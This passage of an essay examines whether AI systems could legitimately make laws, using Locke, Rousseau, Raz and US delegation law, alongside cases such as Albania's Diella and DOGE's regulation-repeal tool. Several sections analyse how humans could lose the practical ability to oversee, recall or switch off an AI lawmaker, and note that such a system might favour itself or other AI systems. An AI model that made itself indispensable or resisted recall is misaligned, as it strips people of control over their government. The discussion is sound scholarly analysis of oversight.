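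That could change. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* said the software would probably at least partly decide which bids win. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government notice, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. In November 2026 Rama announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in a new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. But choosing a company to build a road under existing law is executing the law. Even if Diella awarded every contract in Albania, it wouldn't be a lawmaker in Locke's sense unless it also set the general rules for awarding them.

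The United Arab Emirates has gone further with drafting. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to use AI to help write laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Under the constitution the cabinet still prepares federal bills, the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them, and the president signs them. A follower of Locke would be more concerned with whether the people ever chose those rulers than with the use of AI in drafting.

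In the United States, a senior official signs each regulation, usually after a White House review and a period for public comment. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to identify regulations for repeal. The housing department had reportedly used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. It also reported that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules only had to be "good enough".

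Formally, the AI drafts and an official adopts in all of these cases. But an official who reviews 100 sections a day has less than five minutes for each, so his signature is weak evidence that he made the decision.

### The machine, the company or the official?

One way to tell who holds the power is to ask who could have changed the rule by making a different choice. In the pollution example, if an engineer at the company that runs the system typed the $25 million figure into a settings file, the company made the rule. If an official instructed the system to choose a figure high enough to justify both cuts, the official made the rule, and the system mostly served to obscure the official's role.

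If a private company made the AI system, the rule against private delegation applies. The company might be selling the same software to the factories, so it could have the self-interest that Coglianese and Lehr think a machine lacks. Courts disagree about how closely an agency must supervise a private body. One federal appeals court considered a private authority that regulates horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional because the authority could investigate, impose fines and sue without the commission's approval. The commission could reverse a penalty, but only at the end of the process. Other appeals courts have disagreed with that ruling. If the first court is right, an agency would be unwise to let a company's AI system impose fines and review only those that people appeal.

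Diella illustrates why the people behind a system matter. Rama said that it was incorruptible partly because it had no cousins. But according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (2026), a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 that agency was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but its builders may well have relatives, and whoever chooses its data and settings could favour them without leaving an obvious trace.

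AI could also move power from many officials to one. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a model trained on a President's speeches and orders that checks every memo and recommendation in the government against the President's likely preferences. Congress may have given a decision about wetlands to the EPA, but the model would in effect give it to the President, who might never have thought about them. Rozenshtein notes that DOGE has already used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs. Sorting emails is far from making rules, but it shows how easily a President's staff can now monitor a large bureaucracy.

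Rozenshtein suggests that courts could use the nondelegation doctrine to make Congress set clear standards for the government's use of AI. That would help, but the Supreme Court so rarely enforces the doctrine that Congress probably shouldn't wait for courts to require those standards.

It is hardest to say who holds the power when nobody chose the figure. A language model might produce $25 million because of a pattern in its training data that no one at the company knows about, and a busy official might approve the limit without asking how the system valued a life. The company could have trained the model differently and the official could have asked, so both deserve some blame, but neither decided that a life was worth $25 million. The factories would have to obey a rule based on a value no person chose. On the broader reading of section 141, that is no better than a rule made by someone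 the people never appointed. An agency could avoid this by making the company list every assumption that would change the result and requiring a named official to approve each one.

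## Could lawmaking power given to AI systems be taken back?

A legislature could usually take lawmaking power back from an AI system by repealing the statute that granted it. But in the United States a President who liked the system's rules could veto the repeal, and in any country the officials who used to write such rules might have retired or forgotten how. These obstacles matter most on the narrower reading of section 141, which bars a legislature only from giving its power away permanently.

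### The right to recall and the ability to use it

Mortenson and Bagley's test for delegation is whether Congress remains legally free to legislate on the same subject. An ordinary statute giving power to an AI system would pass this test, because a later Congress could repeal it. The statute would pass even if switching the system off would stop food inspections and pension payments the next morning.

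Locke thought a people's right to save itself was worth little without the means to do so. He doesn't discuss a legislature that has the right to recall a power but can't use it in practice, but the same reasoning applies, because voters would control an AI system mainly through their representatives. If they elected a new parliament to get rid of the system and the parliament couldn't, the election would not have changed who made the rules.

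A defence of AI lawmaking that relies on recall must show that people would have the practical ability to take the power back, as well as the legal right. That ability is a matter of degree, since almost every repeal does some harm. A fair test might be whether people could take over the work within a year or two without causing so much harm that no sensible legislature would vote for the change.

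### What happened when Congress tried

Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that American presidents get emergency powers mainly from Congress, which makes these powers a useful test case. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a President who declares an emergency can use special powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a majority vote in each house, without the President's signature.

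Congress used to reserve a right to cancel decisions made under powers it had delegated, but it lost that right in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the immigration service used a power Congress had delegated to let him stay. The House of Representatives used its reserved right to cancel that decision. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. Justice Byron White dissented. He thought that vetoes like the House's had let Congress delegate without losing control, and that without them it would have to write impossibly detailed statutes or give up its lawmaking to the executive.

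Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985, so ending an emergency now requires a resolution that the President can veto. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain the veto, a difficulty Randolph predicted in 1803. At the hearing in the tariff case, Justice Gorsuch called the result a "one-way ratchet".

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end national emergencies, and only one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). President Biden signed that one in 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency. In 2019, President Trump vetoed two resolutions to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. The Senate voted 53 to 36 to override the second, seven votes short.

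Congress often didn't want to end an emergency, so these figures overstate how helpless it was. In 2023 the House voted on five resolutions to end emergencies that authorized foreign sanctions, and none got more than 30 votes. The 1976 law also requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should continue, but Congress has mostly ignored this requirement. Presidents have declared 91 emergencies under the law, and more than half are still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and the President last renewed it in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

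In the tariff dispute, Senate majorities did try to take Congress's power back. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. It did so again in October, by 50 to 46, and also voted against the emergency tariffs on Brazil and the rest of the world, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Rebuked Over Canada Tariffs as Midterm Anxieties Grow* reported. But House leaders had already prevented a vote in their chamber. The emergencies law gives a committee 15 calendar days to act on a resolution, and in March 2025 the House declared that the remaining days of the session would not count toward that limit. Roll Call's *Senate rejects resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote* (2025) describes a similar block on votes about the worldwide tariffs.

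The block lapsed in February 2026, and the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* put the chance of overriding the expected veto at close to zero. It noted that a month earlier the House had failed to override vetoes of two bills that had originally passed by more than two-thirds, because many Republicans switched sides. Support for a bill before a veto can therefore overstate Congress's ability to override it.

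Congress still hadn't ended any of the tariff emergencies when the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February that the statute didn't authorize tariffs. That ruling would be little help in taking back powers that Congress had clearly granted to an AI system, because it was based on the Court's view that Congress had never granted the tariff power.

The 2026 war with Iran showed how little a majority vote in Congress can do without the President's signature. The House voted 215 to 208 in June for a resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces, and the Senate adopted it 50 to 48, but it had no force of law. A White House official said it had "no significance" and argued that a ceasefire had already ended the fighting, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The war is a weaker comparison than the tariffs, because Trump relied on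 his own constitutional powers as commander-in-chief, not on a grant from Congress.

Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto "effectively insurmountable". That slightly overstates the difficulty, since Congress can also bargain with the President. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, describes how, after members failed to override a veto about the war in Yemen, they put limits into defence bills, which Trump accepted because he needed the money. A later President may also agree to a repeal, as Biden did with the COVID-19 emergency.

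An AI system could not veto a law taking back its power, but a President might veto one to protect a system that reliably produced the rules he wanted. He would have less reason to protect a system that produced rules without regard to his wishes.

### How a government could become dependent

Even a unanimous legislature could find it hard to take back a power if nobody else could do the work. Suppose an AI system has set a country's pollution limits for 15 years. The scientists who once drafted them have retired, and few students have trained to replace them. Factories have bought equipment to meet the system's limits, and insurers use its forecasts to set their prices. Parliament could quickly repeal the statute that gave the system this power, but it might need years to rebuild an office able to set the limits.

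*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls part of this problem "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill when they expect AI to replace it, so the skill can start to disappear before AI is able to do the job. The shortage of skilled people is then another reason to use AI.

They argue more broadly that people could permanently lose control of their governments without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives citizens influence beyond their votes. They can strike or protest, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI takes over this work, governments will have less need to keep people content. Countries that refuse to use AI may fall behind their rivals, so each has a reason to keep using it even if all of them would prefer to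 stop.

Locke's last remedy against a legislature that betrays its trust is for the people to take up arms. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop an uprising before it started. Under such a government, the people would still have Locke's right to resist but hardly any chance of succeeding.

Their main evidence about states comes from countries that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Such governments are often less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of one source of public influence. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its offices and serve in its army, though.

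*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes the scenario, points out that such accounts assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is a serious weakness if losing power would provoke people to interrupt the progress. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and they might elect a government that restricts AI long before AI controls the police. In reply to a similar objection, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That could delay a reaction, but it's hard to be confident it would prevent one everywhere.

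The weaker claim about skills is easier to accept, and it is enough to cast doubt on whether lawmaking power could be taken back. A government could lose the ability to write its own pollution limits even if it still had free elections and human soldiers.

### When overseers can't judge the system

Legislators might also keep an AI system because they can't tell whether it is doing a bad job. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a system far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited mandate, people have the legal power to override it, and its authority needs periodic renewal. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do what it was told.

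Rost offers central banks as a comparison. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can question its governor, and their own economists can check whether inflation is near the target. The government can eventually appoint a new governor. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work.

Rost argues that with a vastly superior system, three checks would fail together. Citizens couldn't assess its reasons, officials couldn't hold it to account, and people affected by its decisions couldn't effectively contest them. All three checks depend on someone who can evaluate the system's work independently. Rost treats the ability to correct the system, the limits on its mandate and the government's resilience if the system breaks down as separate problems.

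Multiple reviewers offer less protection when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss one bad rule in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one bad rule in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same misleading summary written by the system, they may miss the same rules, in which case one bad rule in ten gets through. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same summary wouldn't help.

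Rost concludes that a formal power to override the system is not enough if people can't use it in practice. This is convincing, but it is less clear how soon it will apply. Much depends on whether the system's reasoning is only hidden, which better tools might fix, or beyond human understanding. People can also judge some results without following the reasoning. For example, legislators can count hospital admissions without understanding a pollution model.

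They also don't have to prove that a system has failed before they dismiss it. Voters dismiss governments for all sorts of reasons, and Locke lets the people judge their own trustees. But a legislature would want to know what harm dismissal would do, and the system might be the only adviser able to estimate that well. It would be unwise to rely on the system's own judgment of whether the country could manage without it.

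A system could also become indispensable through a series of sensible decisions. Rost describes legislatures that see good results on one subject and then hand over another. Each grant might be easy to revoke when the legislature makes it, but after 20 of them there may be no department with enough staff left to take back any of the work.

### Is software easier to control than a bureaucracy?

In some ways an AI system should be easier to control than a government department. Engineers can copy it, test it on thousands of past cases and restore last year's version if an update goes wrong. A minister can't do any of this with 5,000 civil servants, who may have secure jobs, powerful friends and their own ideas about policy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems, if people can control them, won't build independent power bases or take bribes, and that people can modify AI systems much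 faster than they can retrain workers.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks bureaucracies are easy to reform, but a weaker one to the worry about recall, because replacing one AI system with another doesn't return the power to people. If a parliament finds that its system sets poor limits and buys a better one from a different company, it has chosen a new lawmaker but still can't make the rules itself. The choice gives it some influence, much as a country that must always have a king gains something from choosing which one.

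Inspecting a model may also be harder than it sounds, because investigators can read every number inside it and still not know why it set a limit. They can question an official under oath, though he may lie. Officials' independence is also sometimes useful, since a department can refuse an unlawful order that software designed to obey would carry out.

### Expiry dates and renewal votes

The simplest remedy is to give the grant an expiry date, as Congress did with Jefferson's powers over Louisiana. An expiry date changes how many votes it takes to end a power that the President wants to keep. The table gives the numbers if every member votes and the Vice President breaks ties in the President's favour.

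| How the power ends | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of both houses, as before *Chadha* | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| New law passed over a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Expiry unless Congress renews it | 218 representatives or 51 senators |

Either house can then end the power by refusing to renew it, but this depends on who can renew it. The 1976 emergencies law already makes emergencies expire after a year unless renewed, as POGO, a watchdog group, explains. But it lets the President renew them, which is how an emergency from 1979 is still in force.

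Members of Congress have proposed to fix this. A 2025 bill on GovInfo would end an emergency after 20 days on which Congress sits, unless Congress passes a law approving it. A draft from the Office of Representative Chip Roy (2026) would require a new law for each renewal. Congress could apply the same rule to power given to AI systems without having to foresee everything that might go wrong with them.

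Renewal votes can become a formality, though. Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the two it left temporary, a power to demand business records, did lapse in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. The government could manage without that power, but if refusing to renew an AI system would leave a country with no working pollution rules, most legislators would vote yes whatever they thought of the system.

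The expiry law should therefore specify what happens after a no vote. The system's existing limits could stay in force until people replace them, so that the system would lose its power to make new rules but the old ones would still apply. De Gaulle's government did something similar in 1944 when it provisionally kept many of Vichy's laws. The legislature would also need advice from people who don't depend on the system or on the company that sells it. Otherwise it would be relying on the system's own reports of its performance when it voted.

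### Keeping people able to take over

An expiry date on an AI system's lawmaking power is much more useful if people can do the work after it passes. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary. The Academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. Restoring it was fairly easy because there were still books and people who could teach it. Pollution science changes faster than navigation by the stars, so a regulator that waited 15 years to take back its work would have more to relearn.

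Staff who only watch a screen will probably lose their skills too. It would be better if they set some limits themselves, perhaps one in 20, before seeing the system's answer. This would keep them in practice, and comparing their limits with the system's would give legislators independent evidence about the system. The agency could also switch the system off for a month every year to find out what breaks while the system can still be switched back on.

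This would be expensive, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cut staff who seem to duplicate a machine's work. The staff wouldn't need to match the machine's speed. If the machine set 1,000 limits a year and the staff could set only 50, parliament could keep the old limits in force and have the staff start with the 50 that mattered most. Parliament would have to accept slower rulemaking and perhaps worse rules for a while, and it should decide whether it could tolerate that before granting the power.

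## Would popular approval make government by AI legitimate?

Popular approval could probably make an AI system a legitimate lawmaker if people could still judge and dismiss it and voted regularly on whether to keep it. Approval could not legitimize a system that nobody could remove, however well it governed.

Suppose a country holds a referendum on letting an AI system make all its ordinary laws in place of parliament. The campaign is free, the vote follows the constitution's own procedure for amendments, and 70 per cent of voters say yes. The people have appointed the new lawmaker themselves, so Locke's complaint in section 141 about a legislature acting alone doesn't apply. (Americans would have to use Article V, which doesn't involve a national vote.)

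A popular vote to hand government to AI might be void, because it would subject people to a ruler they can't judge or remove. It might instead be valid under certain conditions, such as a power of recall and government by standing laws. Some philosophers would say that approval matters less than how well the system governs, and others that it counts only while people keep renewing it.

### A kind ruler that nobody can remove

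A vote for government by AI is easiest to attack if the system is too advanced to assess and too well protected to switch off. In section 91 Locke argues that the subjects of an absolute prince are worse off than people in the state of nature, who can at least judge whether someone has wronged them and try to defend themselves. Locke thought people couldn't give up this judgment even if they wanted to, so a vote to give it up would have no effect.

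Jean-Jacques Rousseau reached a similar conclusion in *The Social Contract* (1762) without Locke's premise that human beings belong to God. He argued that a people dissolves itself when it simply promises to obey, because it no longer has a will of its own. On this view, the referendum would end the people's existence as a political body.

Philosophers who understand freedom as the absence of domination hold that it is wrong for anyone to be subject to another's unchecked will, even a benevolent one, so a supporter's assurance that the AI would treat everyone kindly would not satisfy them. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, uses the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law of the time lets him stop her whenever he chooses, so she has every reason to flatter him. Pettit thinks Nora is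 unfree even when Torvald leaves her alone, because she acts only with his permission.

Consenting to someone's power doesn't make people any freer under it, and a single vote to hand government to an AI system doesn't check what the system does in the years that follow. Locke adds in section 137 of the Second Treatise that nobody can be sure a ruler's will is better than other people's just because he has more force behind it.

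An AI system might not have a will, in which case it couldn't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, just as a flood can ruin people's lives without dominating them. But if the system only carries out instructions, people are subject to whoever gives the instructions. If it has no will and nobody controls it, people are exposed to something powerful that they can't influence. Nobody has a duty to obey a flood, and it is hard to see why anyone would have a duty to obey such a system.

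The best objection is that this argument would condemn governments that most people accept. Americans can't vote out Supreme Court justices, who serve for life, and very few of them could check a central bank's forecasts. But Congress can impeach a justice, and outside economists can challenge a forecast. Pettit himself holds that a government doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control over it, which doesn't require every citizen to control every official. So the objection shows that a free people can have some officials who are hard to remove, but it doesn't show that they can have a system that nobody can remove. The argument from domination has much less force against an AI system that people can easily dismiss.

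### An appointed lawmaker under standing laws

Suppose the amendment required the system to publish general laws before they take effect, left human judges to decide cases under those laws, and let a majority of voters dismiss the system at any time. Suppose it also required the government to keep enough trained staff to take over. Locke would have trouble calling this amendment void, because the people would have chosen their lawmaker and the form of its laws, and could take its power back. He does write in section 141 of laws made by "such Men", but he wasn't considering nonhuman lawmakers.

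A better Lockean objection is that an AI lawmaker wouldn't live under its own laws. Locke preferred assemblies partly because their members have to obey the laws they make. In section 138 he says people have little to fear for their property from an assembly whose members become ordinary subjects again when it dissolves. In section 143 he calls being subject to their own laws a "new and near tie" on lawmakers to serve the public good, and warns that people who both make and execute the laws may exempt themselves.

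An AI system could easily meet part of Locke's requirement that lawmakers be subject to their own laws. Locke says in section 94 that nobody in civil society can be exempt from its laws, and judges could enforce the law against an AI system, for example by ordering its operators to delete data it had collected illegally. But in section 143 he says that being subject to their own laws ties lawmakers to the public good, and this works because they suffer from their own bad laws. A legislator who doubles the tax on houses pays more on his own. An AI system owns no house and draws no pension, so it would lose no money by doubling that tax or halving pensions.

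Many people seem to share this objection. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. One of the most popular explanations was that humans should decide because decisions affect them, not the AI. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed.

A supporter could reply that Locke wanted lawmakers to live under their own laws as a remedy for selfishness, and that an AI system that wants no money or land wouldn't be tempted to take other people's. This is a good reply, especially since human legislators don't always live under their own laws either. The US Congress exempted itself from many workplace laws until 1995. But living under their own laws also helps lawmakers notice problems with them. A legislator who has to fill in a confusing new tax form finds out that it is confusing, while an AI system would depend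 on someone reporting the problem. The company that runs the system may also have selfish interests, even if the system has none.

If an AI system had interests of its own and could suffer from a bad law, it might be subject to its laws in the way Locke wanted. But it might favour itself, or other AI systems, over people. It would also make laws all year round, like the permanent assemblies Locke distrusted.

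Locke can't have thought this tie strictly necessary, since he lets a people give lawmaking power to one man for life. So the amendment would probably be valid, but the amendment would lack one of his main safeguards. The people could restore that safeguard by requiring an elected assembly to approve the most important laws. But if the assembly had to approve every law, the AI system would only be drafting them.

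### Should good results count for more than approval?

If an AI system governed much better than any parliament, it might seem unimportant whether anyone had voted for it. The Jakarta Post (2026) compares rule by algorithm to technocracy, or rule by experts, whose legitimacy comes from its results rather than from how its rulers gained power.

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a careful version of this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls it the service conception of authority, because it holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Raz argues that someone normally has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their orders than by relying on your own judgment. For example, a walker crossing a glacier has good reason to avoid crevasses. If her guide judges the ice better than she does, she will be safer following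 his orders. She should also follow them instead of weighing them against her own judgment, because weighing them would let her mistakes affect the decision again.

Raz applies this test person by person and subject by subject. He suggests that a government might have authority over most people on drug safety, but not over an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, an AI system might have authority over pollution limits but not over schools. Consent plays a much smaller part, since agreeing to follow bad directives doesn't make them any better. The votes of the 70 per cent who supported the system would not give it authority if it governed badly, and the 30 per cent who voted against it would still have to obey if it governed well.

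There is some evidence that people value participation mainly for its results. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money from a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax went to one of ten organisations, chosen at random unless participants paid for a say in the choice. They paid more, and evaded less tax, when they had more influence. But most also expected others to pick organisations they liked themselves, so Engel concludes that they wanted influence largely to send the money where they wanted. The experiment didn't test whether they would have been just as happy with a machine that chose well without asking them.

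The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues against Raz that being good at directing people is different from having a right to direct them. You might retire richer if you obeyed a certain investment adviser, but she can't order you to save, and you don't wrong her by ignoring her. Raz could answer that governments have to settle some matters for everyone at once, such as which side of the road to drive on. That shows a country needs a lawmaker, but not that whoever would do the job best may take it without the public's permission.

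Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, and choosing a country's laws may be another. Many people seem to feel this way even about their jobs. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90 per cent of Europeans preferred a human boss to a flawless AI. The university surveyed over 3,000 adults in ten countries, according to its announcement, *Europe Tilts East*.

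People also disagree about what counts as governing well, and so do AI systems. Engel reports a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked four language models whether to sacrifice one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. Three were still willing to save the five by pushing someone off a bridge, but Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant. Instructions to follow a particular moral theory changed some models' answers much more than others'. Newer models may answer differently, but choosing a model would still partly mean choosing values, and a country can't do that just by asking which model governs best.

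### Why Locke distrusted good rulers

Locke takes good results seriously. He writes in section 164 that a good prince "cannot have too much prerogative", or freedom to act without a law. In section 165 he adds that England's wisest kings had the most prerogative because people saw that they used it well. He concedes in section 166 that "god-like princes" had some claim to arbitrary power, since God rules the universe that way.

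Locke worried about the successors of good rulers. In section 94, he imagines early peoples who let one excellent man rule them, with no safeguard except their confidence in his honesty and wisdom. Custom then made his position seem sacred, and successors "of another Stamp" inherited it. This is why Locke warns in section 166 that good princes endanger liberty.

An AI system could raise the same problem as a ruler who dies and leaves his power to a worse son, because companies often replace their models, and a new version can behave differently under the same name. A country might spend ten years learning to trust one version and then be governed by another overnight. Whoever approved the update would have appointed a new lawmaker, which Locke says only the people may do.

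The country could forbid updates, but its AI lawmaker would then become more out of date every year and keep any faults that people found in it. It would be better for the amendment to say how people must test and approve each new version, much as Locke's people set the rules for choosing an assembly's successors.

### Approval that has to be renewed

With regular votes, people would never have to trust the system for longer than one term. The votes would also give a say to people who were too young to vote in the referendum or not yet born. In 1789 Jefferson suggested to Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then.

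Theorists of the social contract disagree about whether consent needs renewing. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau with the twentieth-century American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick. They ask whether each theorist bases legitimacy on correct procedure, on moral standards such as rights, or on citizens' recognition of the government as their own, and whether consent must be explicit or can be tacit or merely hypothetical. They conclude that governments' present uses of AI fall short of all five theories.

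Chung and Schiff treat AI as a means by which people exercise power, not as a ruler. Still, their account of consent suggests what each theorist might think of the referendum.

| Theorist | What counts as consent | What this suggests about the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A founding agreement, followed by obedience | One vote is enough while the system keeps the peace |
| Locke | Joining a society, or using its land and roads while free to leave | The vote counts, but the system can forfeit its power |
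| Rousseau | Taking part in making the laws | No vote is enough if people then stop making laws |
| Rawls | What free and equal people would accept under fair conditions | The vote matters less than whether the system's rule is fair |
| Nozick | Each person's voluntary agreement | The vote binds only those who agreed |

Rousseau came closest to imagining an AI lawmaker. He wrote that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that understood all human passions without feeling any of them. But this lawgiver could only draft laws. The people had to vote on the drafts, because they could not give away their right to make laws even if they wanted to.

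Chung and Schiff recommend combining the five theories. From Hobbes they take the rule that somebody must be clearly responsible for every decision, and from Locke the rule that governments must be able to reverse decisions that affect people's rights. They add public participation from Rousseau, tests of fairness from Rawls, and from Nozick the requirement that people keep practical alternatives to using an AI system. These rules are sensible for a welfare office but less helpful in deciding who may rule, because a people can't both bind itself for good, as Hobbes wanted, and keep a right to change its mind, and because citizens can't choose a practical alternative to the criminal law.

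Madison replied to Jefferson that governments that kept expiring would be unstable and lose people's respect, and that people could consent tacitly by leaving a law in place. This is a fair objection to letting a whole constitution lapse, but it is weaker here because if voters refused to renew the AI system, the rest of the constitution would stay in force and parliament could go back to making laws.

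A more serious problem is that the votes may not be free. If the country couldn't manage without the system, voters would have little real choice. Engel also points out that governments may use AI to tailor information to each person and persuade them that the government is doing well. Voters would need news and advice from sources that neither the system nor its operators controlled. They would also need a way to dismiss the system between votes. Rousseau mocked the English for thinking they were free when, he said, they were free only while electing a parliament.

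### Whose approval counts?

A national referendum treats the people as one body, but those who vote no might mostly belong to one region or religion. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that government by algorithm also needs the approval of communities within a country. They draw on Protestant writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who thought that political authority came from a covenant, a solemn agreement binding both rulers and subjects. According to one of these sources, the *Vindiciae contra Tyrannos*, subjects could lawfully resist a king who broke the covenant.

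Mei and Broyde take three principles from this tradition:

1. The people must authorize any AI system that exercises public power. Here they cite section 141.
2. Tribes, towns, and bodies such as tenant councils must be free to accept or refuse such systems in their own affairs.
3. Individuals may resist a system that intrudes on their conscience, and they need only show a credible threat, not actual harm.

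They are writing about present uses of AI, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, but the same principles would restrict a referendum that handed government to AI. No majority could impose an AI lawmaker on a tribe's internal affairs or let it prescribe what people must believe.

Local refusal makes sense for a chatbot in a town's schools but works badly for general laws, because smoke from a town that rejected the system's pollution limits could drift into neighbouring towns that had accepted them. Mei and Broyde also rely on *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court held that the federal government gets its power directly from the people. But the Court used that principle to stop Maryland from taxing a national bank, so the case is an awkward precedent for letting part of a people refuse what the whole has approved.

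Their right to resist is also more limited than it sounds. They accept that American constitutional law doesn't recognise it in the older sense. They say a person can still challenge the government in court before it punishes him, but this is valuable only while the courts are independent of the AI system.

### Do people want AI lawmakers?

Opinion survey results vary widely depending on the question. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the results of a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. If AI continued to improve, 41 per cent would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions", while 49 per cent would oppose it. Fewer, 36 per cent, supported revising the Constitution so that an AI system would determine people's rights,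 and 56 per cent opposed it.

The wording probably raised support, because each of these questions mentioned Americans' unhappiness with their current institutions. A director of the Heartland Institute, the think tank that sponsored the poll, called the results evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory", according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*.

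American adults of all ages were less keen in a June 2025 survey described in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Sixty per cent opposed giving AI a role in decisions about how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). By contrast, 74 per cent thought it should play a role in forecasting the weather.

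People may be more willing to share power with AI than to hand it over. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also describes a 2018 mayoral election in Tama, a city of 150,000 people near Tokyo, in which a candidate who promised to let AI run the city won about 4,000 votes. The "AI mayor" received only 516 votes in a 2022 election.

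The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people online across 69 countries. Its sample was mostly young and urban, so it doesn't represent any country's population. Among respondents, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them, while 49.7 per cent wanted one to help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

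The 36.6 and 3.7 per cent come from different questions, so the gap between them isn't exact. Still, many people evidently think AI could decide better than politicians but don't want it to. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but people can trust a chatbot's advice without wanting to give it power.

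These surveys suggest whether a referendum might pass, but answering one isn't consent. Someone who says yes to a pollster gives up nothing and is free to change her mind. Locke holds that the people confer lawmaking power by a "positive voluntary Grant", and a grant needs terms. The question to young Americans left out which system would rule, who would run it and how voters could get rid of it.

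Surveys are better at showing that consent is missing than that it exists. Chung and Schiff suggest regularly surveying people on whether they think government by algorithm is fair. If a government gradually let AI systems make its laws without holding a vote, it might claim that the public had tacitly accepted the change by not protesting. A survey in which most people opposed the change would be good evidence against that claim.
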